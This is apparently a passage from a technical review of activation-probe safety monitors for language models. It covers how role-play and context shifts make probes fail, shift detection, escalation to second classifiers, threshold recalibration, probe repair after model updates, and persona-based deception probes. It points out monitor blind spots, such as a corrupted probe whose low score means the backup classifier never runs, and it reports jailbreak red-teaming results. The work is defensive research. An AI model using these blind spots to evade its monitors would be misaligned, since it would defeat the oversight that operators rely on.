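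For a misuse monitor, the equivalent would be to add a request that is known to be harmful or known to be harmless and check whether the monitor flags it. This would reveal a threshold that had become too high or a direction that no longer separated the two classes. But a blunt test request may be much easier to detect than the disguised one the user is working towards, so the monitor could pass the test and still miss the real attack. The added request could also change the context enough to make the monitor work normally again, just as one self-critical exchange partly undid the reversal in Gemma.

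### An experiment that would settle the matter

Testing a safety monitor on requests already labelled harmful or harmless is the most practical way to find out whether shift alarms predict its failures. Researchers would freeze the monitor and collect three groups of conversations: harmless ones with normal changes of topic, harmless role-plays, and adversarial ones. At several points in each conversation, they would make a copy and add the labelled requests to it. The monitor's errors on these requests would show when it had stopped working, whether or not anyone was attacking it.

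*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tests probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. It uses five settings of increasing difficulty, from training data that matches the test data to a single training dataset from a different task, and keeps the amount of training data constant. A similar scale for conversations would show whether larger shifts bring more monitor errors, or whether some large shifts cause few errors and some small ones cause many.

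If the monitor normally catches 75% of harmful requests, testing it on 40 of them at each point would be enough to notice a fall to 50%, because that drop is more than three times the standard error. Measuring false alarms takes more requests. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 5%, the average number of false alarms would rise from 0.4 to 2 with 40 harmless requests, and from 3 to 15 with 300. Since most of each copied conversation is the same, software could reuse the earlier computation and process only the added requests.

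The researchers would then test whether the shift statistic contributes anything beyond the monitor's own score. A monitor makes more errors when a score is close to the threshold, so the score already gives some warning, and it costs nothing. A simple model for the comparison is:

log-odds of a monitor error = a + b|s − c| + dW

Here s is the monitor's score, c is its threshold and W is the shift detector's statistic. The researchers would fit a, b and d on some conversations and predict the errors in others, with and without W. Both versions should include conversation length, because otherwise W could improve the predictions only by tracking length. The fitting data should exclude whole types of role-play and attack, because the shift detector is meant for new types.

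Better average prediction wouldn't be enough, for the same reason that a good AUROC isn't. The researchers should fix the false-alarm rate, say at 1% of conversations, and report how many monitor failures the detector caught and how many tokens after the start of each failure it caught them. A false alarm is an alarm in any conversation, including a role-play, where the monitor was still working. Confirming a 1% rate would take at least 299 such conversations, and about 100 conversations with a monitor failure would be enough to measure the share caught to within 10 percentage points.

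How often an alarm means that the monitor has failed could depend heavily on which conversations engineers use to calibrate the detector. Suppose the monitor fails in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and the detector catches 60 of those failures. The monitor still works in the other 900, which are 700 ordinary chats and 200 role-plays. If engineers set a 1% false alarm rate across all 900, the detector raises 9 false alarms, so 60 of its 69 alarms (87%) are real failures. If they set the 1% rate on ordinary chats only, and the detector also raises an alarm in half of the role-plays, it raises 107 false alarms, so only 60 of its 167 alarms (36%) are real failures.

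## What can a system do after an alarm?

A shift alarm is useful only if the system can respond to it without disrupting harmless conversations. The system can pass the conversation to a classifier that uses more compute, reset the safety monitor's threshold, or repair or replace the monitor. Only the first response is quick enough to help in the conversation that triggered the alarm. The others need new data, so they mostly protect later conversations of the same kind.

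| Response | What the alarm has to establish | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate to another classifier | The monitor may be unreliable | None at the time |
| Recalibrate the threshold | Which regime is active, and since when | Harmless examples from that regime |
| Repair or replace the probe | The probe's direction has failed, and not only its threshold | Labelled examples, or the same text processed in both regimes |

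Activation capping might also return the activations to a region where the monitor works, but Lu and colleagues tested it only as a way to prevent harmful replies.

### Escalation at Anthropic

The best-documented example of escalation is the system at Anthropic that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Its purpose is to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations at every token. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange, including the user's side, to a second classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

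z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Each z is a raw score, taken before applying σ. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so a strongly negative classifier score can cancel the probe's alarm.

The researchers smoothed the probe's scores so that one odd token wouldn't trigger an escalation. In training, they averaged the raw scores of the latest 16 tokens. In use, the system mixes each new score into a running average, as TrajGuard does, so it stores only one number. Unlike CUSUM, a moving average gradually discards old evidence. If harmless tokens score −4, a lasting rise to −1 would raise the average only to about −1, so with a threshold of zero it might never trigger an escalation. A CUSUM designed for a small shift would keep adding up the difference.

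Training the probe to respond at the right moment was harder, because each label covered a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening. The researchers therefore gave each token a weight proportional to e^(z̄/τ), where z̄ is the token's smoothed score and τ = 1. A token that scores 2 counts about 148 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, and raise its score once the harm appears. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked best.

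Most of the saving in compute comes from the first stage. An earlier version of the system used two text classifiers in sequence, and the smaller one, which had to read everything, used about 77% of the compute. A probe uses almost none. The table compares the versions, with compute shown relative to the original design.

| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
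|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate for the last system comes from a month in which it scored real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system would have refused 0.05%, so fewer than one escalation in a hundred would have ended in a refusal. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its first published system, with about 1% more compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic. However, two of the three text-only systems in the table refused slightly less than the last system. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the refusals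 were correct.

Attackers can adapt to a monitor they know about, so results on a fixed set of attacks overstate the protection it gives. The researchers therefore paid people to look for new jailbreaks, and counted a vulnerability as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. In about 1,700 hours of work, the testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system. They found no attack that got it to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

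This is an impressive result for a system that uses so little compute, but one vulnerability is too few to rank it above the others. Even if the true rate were the same as for the two text classifiers, testers would have about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The systems also protected different Claude models, and some of the questions and rewards changed between rounds of testing.

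### The cost of a false alarm

If the system blocks after every alarm, each false alarm means refusing a harmless user, whereas escalating to a second classifier resolves most false alarms with a little extra compute. Let B be the loss from refusing a harmless user, C the loss from running the second classifier once, and f the share of harmless escalations that it still refuses. The expected loss from a false alarm is then B with blocking and C + fB with escalation.

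If B is $1, C is a tenth of a cent and f is 1%, a false alarm costs $1 when the system refuses and about 1.1 cents when it escalates. With escalation, the first stage can therefore raise about 90 times as many false alarms for the same total cost. But if a person did each check at a cost of $3, escalating would cost more than refusing.

Tolerating more false alarms allows a lower threshold, which catches more attacks. Take the earlier example where harmless scores average 0, harmful ones average 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.29 blocks 0.05% of harmless messages and catches 39% of harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 1.60 sends 5.5% of harmless messages and 92% of harmful ones to the second classifier. If that classifier confirms 95% of the harmful messages it receives, the system catches 87% overall.

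The second classifier must also work in the regime where the probe has failed. CPD Online's gate and TrajGuard's judge both let some attacks through because the second model misclassified them. A model that reads text can still be a useful backup, since Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer multi-turn attacks than the rolling attention probe for Gemini did.

Anthropic's system has no protection against a regime shift that lowers the probe's scores, because the second classifier never runs when the probe's score is low. A shift detector could escalate a conversation whenever its regime changes, whatever the probe's score. The formula that combines the two scores would also have to change. Suppose a role-play has corrupted the probe, which gives −6, while the classifier correctly gives 4. The weighted score is −1.5, so the probe's error outweighs the classifier's correct score. After a shift alarm,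 it would be safer to use the classifier's score alone.

Cunningham and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but it would probably add little compute. Suppose a shift detector raises an alarm at the fifth turn in 5% of 20-turn conversations, and the classifier checks every exchange from then on. That adds checks on 4% of all exchanges, less than the 5.5% that the probe already escalates. A shift detector that only calls a classifier can therefore reasonably have a false-alarm rate that would be unacceptable for blocking.

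### Rebuilding a threshold

Xie argues that operators should design calibration and change detection together. Calibration produces scores whose behaviour in the old regime is known, such as each new score's rank among the scores of harmless inputs. If the change detector monitors those same scores, an alarm is direct evidence that the calibration may no longer hold. Until the operator has restored the calibration guarantee for the new regime, Xie suggests options such as switching to a fallback system, adding human review or suspending a feature. The argument is sensible, but the paper is a discussion piece with no experiments.

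Shire and Kim provide some evidence for focusing on the threshold. After a model update, they ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimated how much the false-alarm rate had changed:

G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Here T is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same after it. Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. If T is 2.33 and the mean of the harmless scores rises from 0 to 0.5 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, the estimated false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 6.4%.

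In one set of tests, this check flagged 92% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A test for any change in the same scores flagged more of those cases but cleared only 54% of the others. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts then brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without new labels.

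This case was favourable because the engineers could run the stored prompts through the updated model. After a change of context, software would have to add those prompts to a copy of the current conversation, as it would for test questions with known answers. Running them in a fresh conversation would only recalibrate the monitor for the old regime.

A rebuilt threshold also needs a lot of data. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, studied forecasts whose error range must be recalibrated from scratch after a break on a known date. Li proves that, with independent observations, the error in how often the range contains the outcome shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations since the break. No method that knows only the break dates can improve on this rate in the worst case. For a monitor with a 1% false-alarm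 target, the standard formula √(0.01 × 0.99/n) gives a typical error of about 1 percentage point with 100 harmless scores, which is as large as the target. Reducing the error to 0.2 points takes about 2,500 scores.

False shift alarms do more harm here than with escalation, because a restart discards data that still applies. By Li's bound, discarding 9,900 of 10,000 observations can make the error in the range's width about ten times larger. Even after real changes, restarting isn't always best. After a simulated shift of five standard deviations, the restarted ranges had an average error of 3.5 percentage points at the 50th forecast, compared with 5.2 for the best of five methods that weren't given the date of the shift. But after central-bank decisions, where the changes were smaller, restarting did worse than all five.

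Li's method also receives the true outcome after each forecast and is given the date of the break. A shift detector has to estimate that date, and any scores from before the shift that are included in the recalibration will distort the new threshold. Leong designed a system in which a shift alarm automatically triggers recalibration, but tested the detector and the recalibration separately, so the study doesn't measure how errors in one affect the other.

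### A threshold for each regime

A system could store a threshold for each regime it has encountered and switch to that threshold when the regime returns. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (Sun and Yu, 2025) uses a similar method for forecasts. It keeps a separate set of past errors for each hidden state, such as day and night in electricity demand, and uses those errors to calculate a range of likely outcomes. Another model estimates the probability of each state, and the final forecast combines the ranges for the most probable states.

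Suppose a safety monitor needs a threshold of 2.33 in ordinary chat and 3.33 in role-play, where all scores are higher by 1. If the system can't tell which regime is active and accepts any score that would be normal in either, it applies the 3.33 threshold everywhere. It then catches only 37% of harmful messages in ordinary chat, instead of 75%. Switching between stored thresholds therefore requires a detector that can identify the regime with some confidence, not just detect that something has changed, which is enough for escalation.

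Sun and Yu also adjust each state's target error rate after every forecast:

α_z ← α_z + γ(α − err)

Here α is the overall target, α_z is the working target for state z, γ controls the size of the adjustment, and err is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. This update keeps the long-run error rate near its target even if the state model is poor. A safety monitor rarely gets the correct answer after each message, so it would need labelled data collected in advance.

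Setting a separate threshold for each regime takes a lot of labeled data. Certifying a 1% false-alarm rate takes at least 299 harmless conversations per regime, so six regimes need about 1,800. If only one conversation in 1,000 enters a regime, an operator would have to search about 300,000 to find enough examples. The operator also needs harmful examples from each regime to measure how many attacks its threshold catches, and refitting the regimes could make the old labels much less useful.

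*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tries to reduce this burden by calibrating clusters of inputs from a small labelled sample. It treats harmful examples and harmless examples from an unfamiliar subject as equally hard to collect. Its results for Llama 3 8B show that setting a separate threshold for each cluster is only a partial solution. In two clusters, most of the unfamiliar harmless inputs scored below the harmful ones, so a threshold could separate them. In another, their scores fell in the middle of the harmful inputs' scores, so no threshold would work well.

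*ConformalGuard* (2026) recommends recalibrating on fresh legitimate examples after any change to the model or its prompt. It also recommends rejecting the scorer if meeting the false-alarm target makes the scorer miss too many harmful cases, in which case the monitor needs repair or replacement.

### Repairing a stale monitor

The most detailed study of repair, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, concerns monitors that become less reliable when a company updates its model. Evan Duan trained linear probes on two open models to detect harmfulness, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals. Duan then froze the probes and tested them after 12 kinds of update, at six layers and with five versions of each probe.

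Fine-tuning the model reduced a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, did so in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes.

The information these probes used was usually still present after the update. In 42 cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated model's activations, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The updated model's activations still separated the two classes, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used.

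Duan repaired the old probes without new labels by running the same text through both versions of the model and fitting a map A from the new activations to the old ones. The repaired score is h(Aφ′(x)), where φ′(x) is the new activation for text x and h is the frozen probe. Suppose a probe's score is the first of two activation values, and an update swaps them. A harmful prompt that used to give (3, 0) now gives (0, 3), so its score falls from 3 to 0. A map that swaps the values back restores the score, and fitting it doesn't require knowing which prompts are harmful.

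The repair worked in all 111 cases that needed it. Duan's standard for success was lenient, since a repair only had to recover at least half of the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but recoveries were often nearly complete. For example, the AUROC for private information was 0.855 before the update and between 0.853 and 0.861 after repair. The text pairs had to be matched correctly, because maps fitted to mismatched pairs failed badly.

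Realigning a probe's direction doesn't necessarily correct its threshold. When Shire and Kim tried this kind of realignment, it preserved AUROC, but the false-alarm rate was often too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5. This happened in all 27 tests with one way of fitting the map and in 13 of 27 with another. Engineers would therefore have to reset the threshold after realigning the probe.

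### Would the repair work after a change of context?

Duan's shifts come from changes to the model's weights, whereas a jailbreak or role-play changes the activations without changing the weights. To apply the repair to a context shift, engineers would need activations for the same text in both regimes, which they could get by running a set of sentences once in a fresh conversation and once in a copy of the current one. The fitted map would then have to work on new sentences and stay accurate for as long as the regime lasted. A single message can change the context again, whereas an updated model's weights stay fixed until the next update.

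The sentences would also have to cover what the probe monitors. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used unlabelled text to transfer probes from one model to another. When that text was movie reviews, the transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.60 for toxicity and 0.52 for jailbreaks, close to chance. When it was safety-related, the AUROC was 0.90 and 0.94. Gemma's truth direction reversed only for questions about the topic of the conversation, so general safety text might not be enough to repair a truth probe in that case.

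A more basic requirement is that the context has changed only how the model encodes the property, not the property itself. If a role-play has made the model treat a false claim as true, the map could restore the activation to what it would have been without the role-play. The probe would then correctly score the claim as false, but it would no longer show what the model currently represents as true. That might be acceptable for a monitor that checks facts, but it could remove the evidence that a lie detector needs.

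### Probes built from personas

A system can also replace the monitor with one that is less sensitive to changes of context. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried this by limiting the information available to a probe. To build a probe for deception, they prompted Llama 3.2 3B to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. Each character answered ten questions under two sets of instructions. They averaged the activations over each character's replies and found the three directions along which the characters varied most. A probe trained only on an activation's positions along those directions has far fewer accidental patterns to learn than one trained on the thousands of numbers in the full activation.

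They did the same for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. They then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using five datasets for each behaviour. The persona coordinates improved AUROC for most pairs of different datasets, particularly where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. Performance fell on some tests where training and test examples came from the same dataset. Results on Llama 3 8B were broadly similar.

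The test sets had only 22 to 201 examples. For a balanced test set of 40, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08, so many individual improvements could be due to chance. The consistency across pairs is better evidence, but the study did not measure false alarms at a fixed threshold or changes within a conversation.

Persona coordinates could also make a monitor worse at handling role-play, because they measure which kind of character the model resembles. Von Klinski and colleagues found that earlier lie detectors failed partly because they had learned to detect the persona instead of the lie. Such a probe might flag a harmless story narrated by a swindler and miss a false answer from an honest-sounding character. Testing the new coordinates on true and false answers given after the same persona prompt would show whether they avoid this problem.
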